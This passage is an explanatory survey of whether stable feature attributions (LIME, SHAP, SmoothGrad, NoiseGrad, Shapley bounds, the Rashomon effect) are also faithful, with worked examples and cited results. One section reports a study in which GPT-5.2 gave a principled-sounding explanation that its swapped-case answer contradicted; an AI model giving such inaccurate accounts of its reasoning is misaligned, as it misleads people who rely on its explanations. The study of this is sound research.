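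LIME gave contradictory rankings of the features behind a prediction about one defendant when it used 100 random variants of the record and when it used 2,000. BayesLIME, a modified version, gives each feature's score an interval that reflects the uncertainty from sampling. With 100 variants the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 they were much narrower, and the defendant's sex clearly ranked first. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 2,000 should narrow it by a factor of about 4.5.

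To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues treated the scores from 10,000 variants as the true ones. Across 13 datasets, the 95 per cent intervals from 100 variants contained those scores between 91.4 and 97.2 per cent of the time. For a similar version of SHAP, the range was 87.9 to 98.4 per cent.

Slack and colleagues' versions of LIME and SHAP were also 53 per cent more stable between inputs, on average, than the originals with the same number of variants, as measured by the local Lipschitz estimate. They did this by choosing the variants about which the fitted linear model was least certain. The models being explained were the same, so much of the originals' instability must have come from how they sampled.

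Sampling more variants makes LIME's scores more consistent but not necessarily more faithful, because the scores settle on those of the best linear fit. For the max function, with variants spread evenly around a tie, that fit gives each input 0.5. The intervals around these scores shrink to nothing, even though neither side of the tie has those slopes. BayesLIME reports the mismatch between the linear fit and the model as a separate error, which does not disappear with more samples.

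*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* describes a test in which both kinds of error appear. A decision tree sorted cases with eight features into six groups, and in each group a different set of three features determined the class. The researchers trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. The top three features varied from run to run, which is sampling error. In some groups, LIME also tended to rank the features that sorted the cases above the three that determined the class within the group, and averaging more runs would not have changed that. When the researchers shrank the neighbourhood to a tenth of its size for one such case, LIME ranked the three local features highest. The first answer was still partly true, because variants from a wide neighbourhood often land in another group, where the sorting features do matter.

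An explainer can also be unstable without any randomness. For tables of numbers, LIME can first sort each feature's values into bins. Khan and colleagues note that two inputs in the same bins receive the same explanation, while two inputs on either side of a boundary may receive completely different ones, however smooth the model is. If one bin for age ends at 40, applicants aged 39.9 and 40.1 may receive different explanations even if the model is linear. Rerunning LIME on either applicant would not reveal this instability.

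### Telling the model's instability from the explainer's

Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources by changing one random seed at a time. They first retrained the model with the explainer fixed, then drew new background records for SHAP with the model fixed. The model generally caused more of the disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while the explainer caused more on datasets with about 45,000. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used a similar procedure on predictions about students in four online courses and found that the model's random start mattered much more than the explainer's seed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) draws the same distinction for circuits, separating variation in the quantity itself from variation that the estimator adds.

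Agreement between runs does not clear the explainer, as LIME's bins illustrate. Hwang and colleagues found another case when they replaced SHAP's background records with a few cluster averages. The scores varied less between runs, but they could differ sharply from the scores computed with all the records. To find out whether a change between two inputs comes from the model, one also has to test the model directly:

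1. Run the explainer several times on each input without changing the model or the settings. Any disagreement between runs on the same input comes from the explainer. Increase the number of samples until this disagreement is much smaller than the difference between the two inputs' explanations.
2. At both inputs, make the change that the explanation is supposed to describe, and record how the model's output responds. For an explanation of a decision, use the probabilities or the difference between two scores. If the responses differ between the inputs in the way the explanations do, the instability comes from the model. If the responses are the same, it comes from the explainer.

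For the max function, lowering x₁ by 0.001 lowers the output by 0.001 at (1.00, 0.99) and has no effect at (0.99, 1.00). The two gradients predict both results, so the instability comes from the model. If x₁ drops by 0.02 instead, the output falls by 0.01 at the first point and 0 at the second, but the gradients predict 0.02 and 0, so only half of the predicted difference comes from the model. In the cat and dog example, changing x₃ never alters the probabilities, so the swings in its score come from the choice to explain a score instead of the decision. A linear model responds to an extra year of age in the same way at 39.9 as at 40.1, so if LIME's explanations of the two applicants differ sharply, the cause is the boundary between the bins.

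## Whether making an explanation more stable makes it more accurate

Averaging an attribution over slightly altered copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient, usually makes the attribution more stable. Yeh and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under certain conditions, this also makes it more accurate. Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad can become less accurate as it becomes more stable. The two results are compatible because their measures of accuracy use input changes of very different sizes.

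### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues test whether an attribution predicts how the output responds to a change. If one subtracts an amount I from the input x, the output falls by f(x) − f(x − I). The attribution e(x) predicts a fall of I · e(x), which is each feature's change times its score, summed over the features. The formula for infidelity compares the two:

infidelity = average over I of [I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

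For the max function at (1.00, 0.99), the gradient overestimates the fall in output by 0.01 when x₁ drops by 0.02, and is exact when x₂ drops by the same amount. On a test of just these two changes, the gradient has an infidelity of 0.01²/2, or 0.00005, while the scores (0.5, 0) have an infidelity of 0.

The best attribution depends on which changes the test includes. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is best when the test changes one feature at a time by amounts approaching zero. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best attribution for that feature is the resulting fall in output divided by the feature's value. If the changes set random groups of features to zero, with a particular weighting of group sizes, the best attribution for each feature is the Shapley value divided by the feature's value.

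Infidelity is also calculated as if the effects of separate features add up. At (1.00, 0.99), setting x₁ to zero lowers the maximum by 0.01 and setting x₂ to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero lowers it by 1.00. No pair of scores predicts all three results, so even the best attribution has some infidelity.

### Explanations that vary more than the model

An explanation that varies much more than the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. Suppose we lower x₁ by 0.2. The gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.2 at (1.00, 0.99) and stay the same at (0.99, 1.00). These points are 0.014 apart, and the model's output, the maximum of the two inputs, never changes by more than the distance moved. The outputs at the two points therefore differ by at most 0.014, both before and after we lower x₁, so the true falls differ by at most 0.028. Since the predicted falls differ by 0.2,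 the errors at the two points must add up to at least 0.172, and the gradient must be wrong by at least 0.086 at one of them. It is wrong by 0.19 at the first point and correct at the second.

Yeh and colleagues prove the general version:

highest infidelity within radius r of x ≥ ((A − B − B′)/2)².

Here A is the largest change in the explanation's predictions within the radius, B is the largest change in the output around x, and B′ is the largest change in the output around x − I, each averaged over the changes I. The inequality holds only if A is at least B + B′. For a drop of 0.005, A is 0.005 and B + B′ is 0.028, so the theorem does not apply. The gradient is exact at both points. Instability can therefore prove that an explanation is inaccurate about large changes without showing whether it is accurate about small ones.

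### What smoothing guarantees

With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each input, SmoothGrad gives the scores (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99), because x₁ is the larger input in 53 per cent of the noisy copies. At (0.99, 1.00) it gives (0.47, 0.53). The Lipschitz ratio between the two points is about 5.6, compared with 100 for the gradient.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood of x. This average can exceed the original max-sensitivity at x, so smoothing can make an explanation less stable at a point where it was stable before. At (1.00, 0.99), smoothing lowers the max-sensitivity from 1.41 to 0.056 for a radius of 0.01. For a radius of 0.005, which does not reach the tie, smoothing raises the max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.028.

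A second theorem concerns accuracy:

infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original over the neighbourhood.

C₁ is small if the model responds to the changes in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood but the explanation's predictions are often far from the model's response at x. C₂ is smaller the more the neighbouring explanations' errors cancel when averaged. If half of the explanations predict 0.01 too much and the other half 0.01 too little, C₂ is 0 and their average is exactly right. If all of them are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, C₂ is 1 and averaging doesn't help.

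The theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ has to be below 0.6. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the bound makes sense only when C₁ is below 0.25. Above that value, the right-hand side of the bound is negative, which is impossible for infidelity.

For the max function and a drop of 0.02, C₁ is about 0.96 at (1.00, 0.99), because the function's response varies across the neighbourhood about as much as the gradient does. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at this point, although smoothing does reduce the error.

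### Smoothing explanations of image classifiers

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on three sets of images, averaging over 50 images from each. These are their results for the gradient, which for the photographs they multiplied by the pixel values:

| | Max-sensitivity before → after | Infidelity before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
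| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Smoothing never increased infidelity or max-sensitivity, but the size of the improvement in one was a poor guide to the improvement in the other. On the small photographs, infidelity fell by 13 per cent but stability did not improve. On the larger ones, max-sensitivity halved while infidelity barely changed.

In one test, the most accurate explanation was also the least stable. Yeh and colleagues designed an attribution method to minimise infidelity when a square patch of the image is removed. On the larger photographs, it had the lowest infidelity of all the methods (0.04) and the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

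The result for digits depends on two choices. The test replaced the whole image with a black one plus noise, about as large a change as possible. Yeh and colleagues also rescaled each explanation by the factor that gave it the best score, so an explanation could score well by getting the relative sizes of the effects right, even if their absolute sizes were wrong.

In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues report increasing the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

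### The trade-off and the smoothed model

Tan and Tian prove that averaging a model over a neighbourhood always gives more robust explanations. They also prove that SmoothGrad loses faithfulness in exchange for this robustness, and argue that the trade-off exists for any model. Much of the difference between their findings and those of Yeh and colleagues comes from how they measure faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that, with Gaussian noise and ordinary distance, the measure amounts to the distance between the explanation and the gradient. The gradient then has a perfect score by definition, and any smoothing that changes it counts as a loss of faithfulness. At (1.00, 0.99), SmoothGrad is 0.67 away from the gradient.

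The max function shows when each verdict is right. Starting from (1.00, 0.99), the two methods predict the following:

| Drop in x₁ | Real fall in output | Gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0106 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.106 |

Smoothing makes an exact prediction for the smallest drop inaccurate, but it nearly corrects a wrong prediction for the middle drop. It also halves the error for the largest drop, although that prediction is still ten times too high.

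SmoothGrad makes these errors because it describes a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy inputs. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. At (1.00, 0.99), the smoothed model outputs about 1.05 instead of 1.00, because the larger of two noisy numbers tends to lie above both original values. If x₁ drops by 0.005, the smoothed model's output falls by 0.0026, as SmoothGrad predicts. SmoothGrad is therefore faithful to the smoothed model, and its accuracy about the original depends on how similarly the two models respond to a given change.

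Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the distortion caused by smoothing an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods. They note that image networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A smoothed map that spreads credit over a whole region would look more sensible than the raw gradient but hide that reliance.

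Smoothing can also make an accurate explanation less accurate. The point (1.05, 0.95) is ten times as far from the tie as (1.00, 0.99), and the gradient there is exact for any drop in x₁ up to 0.1. SmoothGrad gives (0.76, 0.24), so it predicts that the output will fall by 0.015 when x₁ drops by 0.02, but the output falls by 0.02.

Smoothing works better for some functions. Yeh and colleagues construct one whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the inputs change. At (20, 11.9), the gradient for the second input is 0, yet raising that input to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing over a very large neighbourhood gives scores close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predict a rise of about 2. The alternations average out over a long distance, whereas the max function has a single switch that separates two distinct kinds of behaviour.

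Tadesse and colleagues leave users to settle the conflict. They choose the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its distance from the gradient and its variation between inputs, rather than smoothing by a fixed amount. If the total squared distance from the gradients and the squared difference between the two explanations get equal weight, the explanations for the two points on either side of the tie are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). Giving stability more weight moves both towards (0.5, 0.5). Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with robust ones.

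*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces a statistical smoothing procedure called MeTFA, whose effect on faithfulness also depended on the measure used. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on conventional measures but greatly raised it on "robust" versions that the paper proposes. The robust versions reward features for staying important under noise, so explanations that have already been averaged over noise will naturally score better on them.

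### Tests with a known answer

Yeh and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew what the model relied on. They placed a picture of a bird or a frog in one half of an image and a caption in the other. They trained one network to rely only on the picture and another to rely only on the caption. They then showed 16 people explanations of both networks and asked which half each network used.

Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but this gain was too small to show people which half of the input the network used, probably because the smoothed maps often highlighted both halves. People identified the correct half in 16 of 32 cases with the smoothed maps and 15 of 32 with the raw maps, while guessing would give 16. With an attribution designed to predict the effect of removing either half, they were right in 28 cases.

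Each feature's true contribution is also known for some simple models. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used two of them, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log odds of a class, so each feature's contribution to the log odds is its weight times its value. In naive Bayes, the log odds also split into one term per feature. On 20 datasets, the paper compared these true contributions with the scores from LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in output.

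| | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz estimate, logistic regression (lower is more stable) | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation with the true scores, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Lipschitz estimate, naive Bayes | 2.62 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation with the true scores, naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

LIME was by far the least stable method, but it was the most accurate on two measures that compare the scores themselves, cosine and Euclidean similarity. Permutation importance was the most accurate by rank correlation, the measure Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer. SHAP was the most stable method and the least accurate on all three measures, for both kinds of model.

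However, the ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers scaled the data. These results are for numerical features rescaled to have an average of 0. Under two other kinds of scaling, SHAP was the most accurate method for logistic regression, although the models predicted about as well as before.

Some of SHAP's apparent inaccuracy may also come from a difference in baselines. The true scores measure each contribution from zero, while SHAP measures it from the average of its background data. If a category has a weight of 2 and applies to 30 per cent of applicants, an applicant outside the category has a true score of 0 but a correct SHAP score of 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6.

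A lower Lipschitz estimate is also not always better in this test. In the model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, raising x₃ by 0.1 raises its true contribution by 0.3, so the correct explanation has a Lipschitz ratio of 3. A method with a much lower ratio would be wrong about some inputs. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are orthogonal. Three methods are too few to establish this in general, but the results show that the most stable of them can be the least accurate, even for a very simple model.

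### Comparing stability and accuracy across methods

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can still check whether methods that score well on stability also score well on some measure of accuracy. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) used 50 photographs to compare the ranking of seven methods by Lipschitz stability with their ranking by each of six measures of accuracy.

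The rank correlation was 0.82 for a measure that uses the explanation to predict the network's output on images very close to the original. It was only 0.04 for *deletion*, which blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class score falls. The average across all six measures was 0.49. Only the correlations with predicting outputs on nearby images were statistically significant. The others could be due to chance, since there were only seven methods.

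The nearby images differed from the original by about as much as if one pixel had been switched from white to black, while deletion blacked out up to half of the pixels. Deletion therefore assumes that the network's response to a half-black image shows how it handled the intact one. Nearby prediction doesn't need that assumption, but it tests only very small changes. Another of the six measures, *average drop*, masks the pixels that the explanation marks as unimportant and records how much the class score falls. A map that marked everything except one corner as important got a perfect score because almost no pixels were masked.

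The strong correlation between stability and accuracy in predicting nearby outputs comes from comparing very different kinds of method. The plain gradient was fairly stable and predicted nearby outputs almost perfectly. Guided Backprop and FEM, which gives the same map for every class, were the least stable and predicted them worst. The correlation does not show that stabilising any one of these methods would make it more accurate.

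SmoothGrad was less stable than the plain gradient in this study, with a Lipschitz score of 2.99 against 0.64. Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged only 10 noisy copies, compared with 200 in Yeh and colleagues' experiments, so random sampling probably caused much of the variation. But SmoothGrad had the best deletion score of the seven methods, 3.81 against 5.84 for the gradient.

Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a different measure of stability that compares predictions instead of scores. They take two neighbouring inputs and use the explanation and model output at each to predict the output halfway between them. The measure is the gap between the two predictions divided by the distance between the inputs. For the max function, the halfway point between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) is (0.995, 0.995), and both gradients predict an output of 0.995 there. The measure is therefore zero, even though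 the gradient has flipped. It penalises an explanation that is always (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 1.0025 from (1.00, 0.99) and 1.0075 from (1.01, 0.99) for the point between them.

This definition of stability tracked accuracy best, ranking the seven methods in the same order as nearby prediction did. The match is partly built in, because this measure and nearby prediction both check explanations against the model's outputs.

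For text, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, treat stability as one of several criteria of faithfulness. They replaced words with synonyms, kept the model's score nearly constant, and searched for the version of the text that changed the ranking of the words most. A further criterion looks for the smallest change to the highlighted words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, that alters the prediction. These are their results for the language model BERT on film reviews, for the gradient and for *occlusion*, which replaces one word at a time with a neutral value and records the effect:

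| | Gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.850 | 0.604 |
| Smallest change that alters the prediction (lower is better) | 0.546 | 0.655 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.371 | 0.498 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.208 |

The gradient did better than occlusion on the two criteria that use small changes, but worse on the two that remove words. On news articles, however, it did better on all four. Each criterion also has a weakness. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency assume that BERT's response to a text with missing words is evidence of how it processes complete texts. The embedding test assumes that the words that mattered are those where a small change could most easily reverse the decision. The stability criterion assumes that the model processes texts with similar scores in similar ways, which can be false, as the example of the max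 function shows.

Lee and colleagues cite this study by Yin and colleagues, but it supports them only weakly. This is because Yin and colleagues count stability as a kind of faithfulness from the start, and in some cases they found fairly low correlations between their criteria.

Average scores can also hide instability. *The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) reports that changing a setting, or even just the random seed, changes the explanations many methods produce, but that these changes do not show up in the methods' average accuracy over a dataset. Suppose one seed gives accuracy scores of 0.9 and 0.5 on two images, and another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Both seeds average 0.7, yet the explanation of each image depends heavily on the seed. A researcher who compares only averages would miss this problem, which matters to anyone who needs to explain a particular image.

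### Making the model more robust

Another way to stabilise an explanation is to train a steadier model, as Khan and colleagues did by limiting how steeply its output could change. Tan and Tian prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so making the model robust also makes its explanations robust. Subhash and colleagues note that when a model serves as its own explanation, the sensitivity of the two is the same, and a penalty during training can lower it.

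Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. The gradient's max-sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary network and 0.21 for the resistant one, and its infidelity was 2.42 for the ordinary network and 0.36 for the resistant one. Part of this drop in infidelity may occur because the resistant network's outputs change less when its inputs change. Infidelity squares the errors, so a model whose outputs change half as much has a quarter of the infidelity, even if the explanation is equally wrong in percentage terms.

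Robustness can also mean that a model stays accurate when a misleading clue disappears, which is different from having stable explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied this kind of robustness in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added clues, such as a coloured square or a type of background, that usually accompanied one kind of garment. They then trained networks in several ways meant to discourage reliance on these clues, and tested them on images in which the clues were random.

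One method Dembinsky and colleagues tested was to include training images that showed only the garment. When the background matched the garment 95 per cent of the time in training, this made a convolutional network more accurate on the test images and more reliant on the garment itself, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. They measured fidelity by replacing parts of the image with an average value and checking whether the parts with the highest explanation scores affected the output earliest and most. They conclude that fidelity cannot be inferred from robustness.

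The study's explanation for a similar result is that an attribution highlighting a coloured square can be very faithful if the network relies on the square. After retraining, the attribution may move towards the garment further than the network's behaviour does, and so become less faithful while looking more sensible. The fidelity test also assumes that replacing a region with its average removes the region's information without adding any. The study did not measure whether the explanations stayed the same under small changes, so its conclusion that a better model need not have faithful explanations is not an argument against stability itself.

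### Consistent answers and self-explanations

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and an observer can test the explanation by using it to predict the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models this way, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed only in age. A second model saw the first model's answer about one case and predicted its answer about the other, once with the explanation and once without it.

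Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

If a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, nobody can predict every answer, so some of the shortfall is unavoidable. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always knew the most likely answer. The ideal gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent. Inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect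 score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Most of the unfaithfulness would remain even if both models always gave their most likely answer.

The measure depends on the predicting model making good use of the information it is given. It also counts a true but incomplete explanation as partly unfaithful. Some of the gain comes from reasons that any capable model could have supplied. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent, while explanations from unrelated models that reached the same answer gave 31.7 per cent.

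The calculation concerns repeated answers, but one of the study's examples shows why repeating an explanation would not make it true either. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Even if GPT-5.2 gave the same two answers and the same explanation in every run, anyone who relied on the explanation would still predict the second answer wrongly.

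## What changes in the weights show

A researcher can also test an explanation by changing the network's weights slightly and computing the explanation again. This produces a different network, whereas noise on the input changes only the case that the network processes. An explanation that was true of the original network may therefore not be true of the changed one.

### Two networks that compute the same function

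Network A computes the max function as x₁ + relu(x₂ − x₁), and network B computes it as x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂), where relu(z) is max(0, z). At (1.00, 0.99), both have the gradient (1, 0).

If we multiply the relu term in each network by 1.1, A's output at this input stays at 1.00 and its gradient stays at (1, 0), because its relu term is 0. Near this input, B becomes x₂ + 1.1(x₁ − x₂), so its output rises to 1.001 and its gradient changes to (1.1, −0.1). The new gradient is correct, because raising x₂ by 0.001 now lowers the output by 0.0001.

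The original gradients were equally true, yet the change alters only one of them. At (0.99, 1.00) the result is reversed. B's gradient stays at (0, 1), while A's changes from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1). The test shows which network uses its relu term at which input. This is useful for describing the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether an attribution correctly describes how the original output depends on the inputs.

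### Averaging over noisy weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, average explanations over noisy copies of the network, much as SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input. In each copy, they multiply every weight by a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They recommend choosing σ so that the network loses about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance. For example, a network with 90 per cent accuracy on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10 per cent, would drop to 86 per cent. They found ten copies sufficient. They also propose FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the input.

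They tested the methods on handwritten digits placed on random photographic backgrounds. These are averages over 256 images, with the plain gradient as the starting point:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation on the digit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
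| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

NoiseGrad cut max-sensitivity by 71 per cent but raised the faithfulness score only from 0.34 to 0.36, a small change compared with the standard deviation of about 0.15 across images. The gain in localisation is larger. The backgrounds were unrelated to the digits, so using them would not have helped the network classify the digits, but it may still have used them.

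Bykov and colleagues suggest that NoiseGrad works because the noise moves the network's decision boundary, the line between inputs that the network assigns to different classes. In some of the noisy copies, the boundary passes close to the image, and the gradient is strong near the boundary. They treat the copies as rough samples from the many networks that could have fitted the training data, and argue that averaging over them gives a broader view of the features behind a prediction.

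But just as SmoothGrad is faithful to a smoothed model, NoiseGrad is faithful to the average of the noisy copies, so it can describe the original network less accurately. If we add independent noise with σ = 0.2 to every weight in A or B, NoiseGrad gives about (0.57, 0.54) at (1.00, 0.99), where the true gradient is (1, 0). In nearly half of the copies, the noise switches the relu term from off to on in A, or from on to off in B. NoiseGrad removes the difference between the two networks, but it also gives x₂ almost as much credit as x₁.

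### How far an attribution can move

For some methods, a small change in what the model computes guarantees a small change in the explanation. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study methods that remove features and record the effect on the output. For exact Shapley values with d features, they prove that

‖e(x; f) − e(x; f′)‖ ≤ 2√d × largest |f − f′|.

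Here e(x; f) is the explanation of model f at input x, and the largest difference between the two models is taken over all inputs, including the artificial ones that the method creates. Two models that compute the same function must therefore receive the same Shapley values. The difference between two models' gradients has no such limit, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed by adding a tiny wave to a classifier's loss.

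With a baseline of zero, A and B both have SHAP scores of (0.505, 0.495) at (1.00, 0.99). Multiplying the relu term by 1.1 changes the scores to about (0.46, 0.54) for A and (0.56, 0.45) for B. The SHAP scores move by about 0.07 in each case, whereas the gradient did not move in A and moved by 0.14 in B. For inputs between 0 and 1, the multiplication changes the output by at most 0.1, so by the theorem the SHAP scores can move by up to 0.28.

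The ranking of A's two features has reversed, although A's output at this input is still 1.00. The new ranking is correct for the altered network. SHAP also runs the network on (0, 0.99), where the output has risen from 0.99 to 1.089.

The theorem can help a company that rounds a model's weights to save memory and wants to know whether its earlier explanations still apply. But its limit on how far an explanation can move is often too loose to answer that question, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. For a 784-pixel image, a difference of 0.01 in the predicted probability allows the explanation to move by up to 2 × √784 × 0.01 = 0.56.

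Lin and colleagues also show that observational SHAP, which fills in missing features with realistic values, depends only on the models' outputs on realistic inputs. This makes the method more stable when the model changes, but it can also make the explanations less faithful. Suppose two features are always equal and average zero, and one model outputs x₁ while another outputs x₂. At (1, 1), observational SHAP gives both models the scores (0.5, 0.5), although each model ignores one of the features. Interventional SHAP gives (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, so its scores change with the model and correctly identify the feature each one uses.

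However, a developer can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from interventional SHAP by changing the model's behaviour only on the unrealistic inputs that the method creates.

### Explanations of retrained networks

Retraining usually changes the weights far more than noise does. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, divided their training images into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time. They then compared the explanations that a method gave for the same image in two networks, only one of which had trained on that image. They propose two measures:

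- *Mean generalisability* (MeGe) is 1/(1 + average distance between the two explanations), over images that both networks classify correctly.
- *Relative consistency* (ReCo) is 1 if a single threshold separates these distances from the larger ones that arise when only one network is right, and 0 if no threshold helps.

These are their results for three methods on photographs, along with a fidelity score. The fidelity score is the correlation between the attributions of groups of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are set to zero:

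| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| MeGe | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| ReCo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

SmoothGrad is meant to steady the gradient against input noise, but it did worse than the plain gradient on both new measures. Stability under one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to stability under another. Fel and colleagues also warn that methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, can get a good MeGe score simply because both explanations contain the same picture.

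Next, they damaged the networks by adding noise to some layers or by training on data with up to 30 per cent wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, but fidelity hardly changed. An explanation can describe a badly trained network as accurately as a well-trained one. MeGe and ReCo depend on whether training leads to the same strategy each time, which is largely a property of the networks.

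A further experiment supports this reading. Fel and colleagues trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. On small colour photographs, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.15 to 0.81 for the gradient, while accuracy stayed similar. ReCo fell for one method, a variant of GradCAM.

ReCo can also penalise a true explanation. Two networks may both rely on an animal's head, yet one may classify the animal as a cat and the other as a dog. Accurate maps of the two networks would highlight the same pixels, and ReCo would penalise that similarity.

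Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested three sources of randomness in training separately. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only the initial weights varied, only the order of the data, or only the dropout, which switches off random units during training. Within each pool, they compared networks that had nearly equal accuracy and predicted the same class for an input, measuring how many top-ranked features the networks shared. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest. The source of randomness made less difference on images.

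Apicella and colleagues caution that a low overlap does not prove that the mechanisms differ. Networks A and B have identical gradients but use their relu terms at different inputs, so a high overlap does not prove that the mechanisms are the same either.

### Equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this phenomenon the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. An analyst who wants an equation that uses only five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many of them may predict almost equally well. As an illustration, Breiman gives three equations with errors within 1 per cent of each other. The first and second have no variable in common, and the first and third share only one. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found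 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that analysts who try to model how data arose could not determine which model generated the data. The problem also affects explanations of a single trained network. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of good models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models can differ in which features matter even when their predictions agree, and attributes this to the kind of model the analyst chose.

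Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, map this disagreement for a whole set of models. They count a model as good if its loss, or total error, is at most 1 + ε times that of the best model. To measure how much each good model relies on a variable, they shuffle that variable's values among the records and divide the new loss by the old one. A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 1.05 means it raises the loss by 5 per cent.

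They applied this to records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Among good logistic regression models, reliance on race ranged from 1 to about 1.05, and reliance on prior criminal history from 1 to about 1.13. Models that relied heavily on one tended to rely less on the other. At the upper limit for race, reliance on criminal history was only between 1.025 and 1.075. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off.

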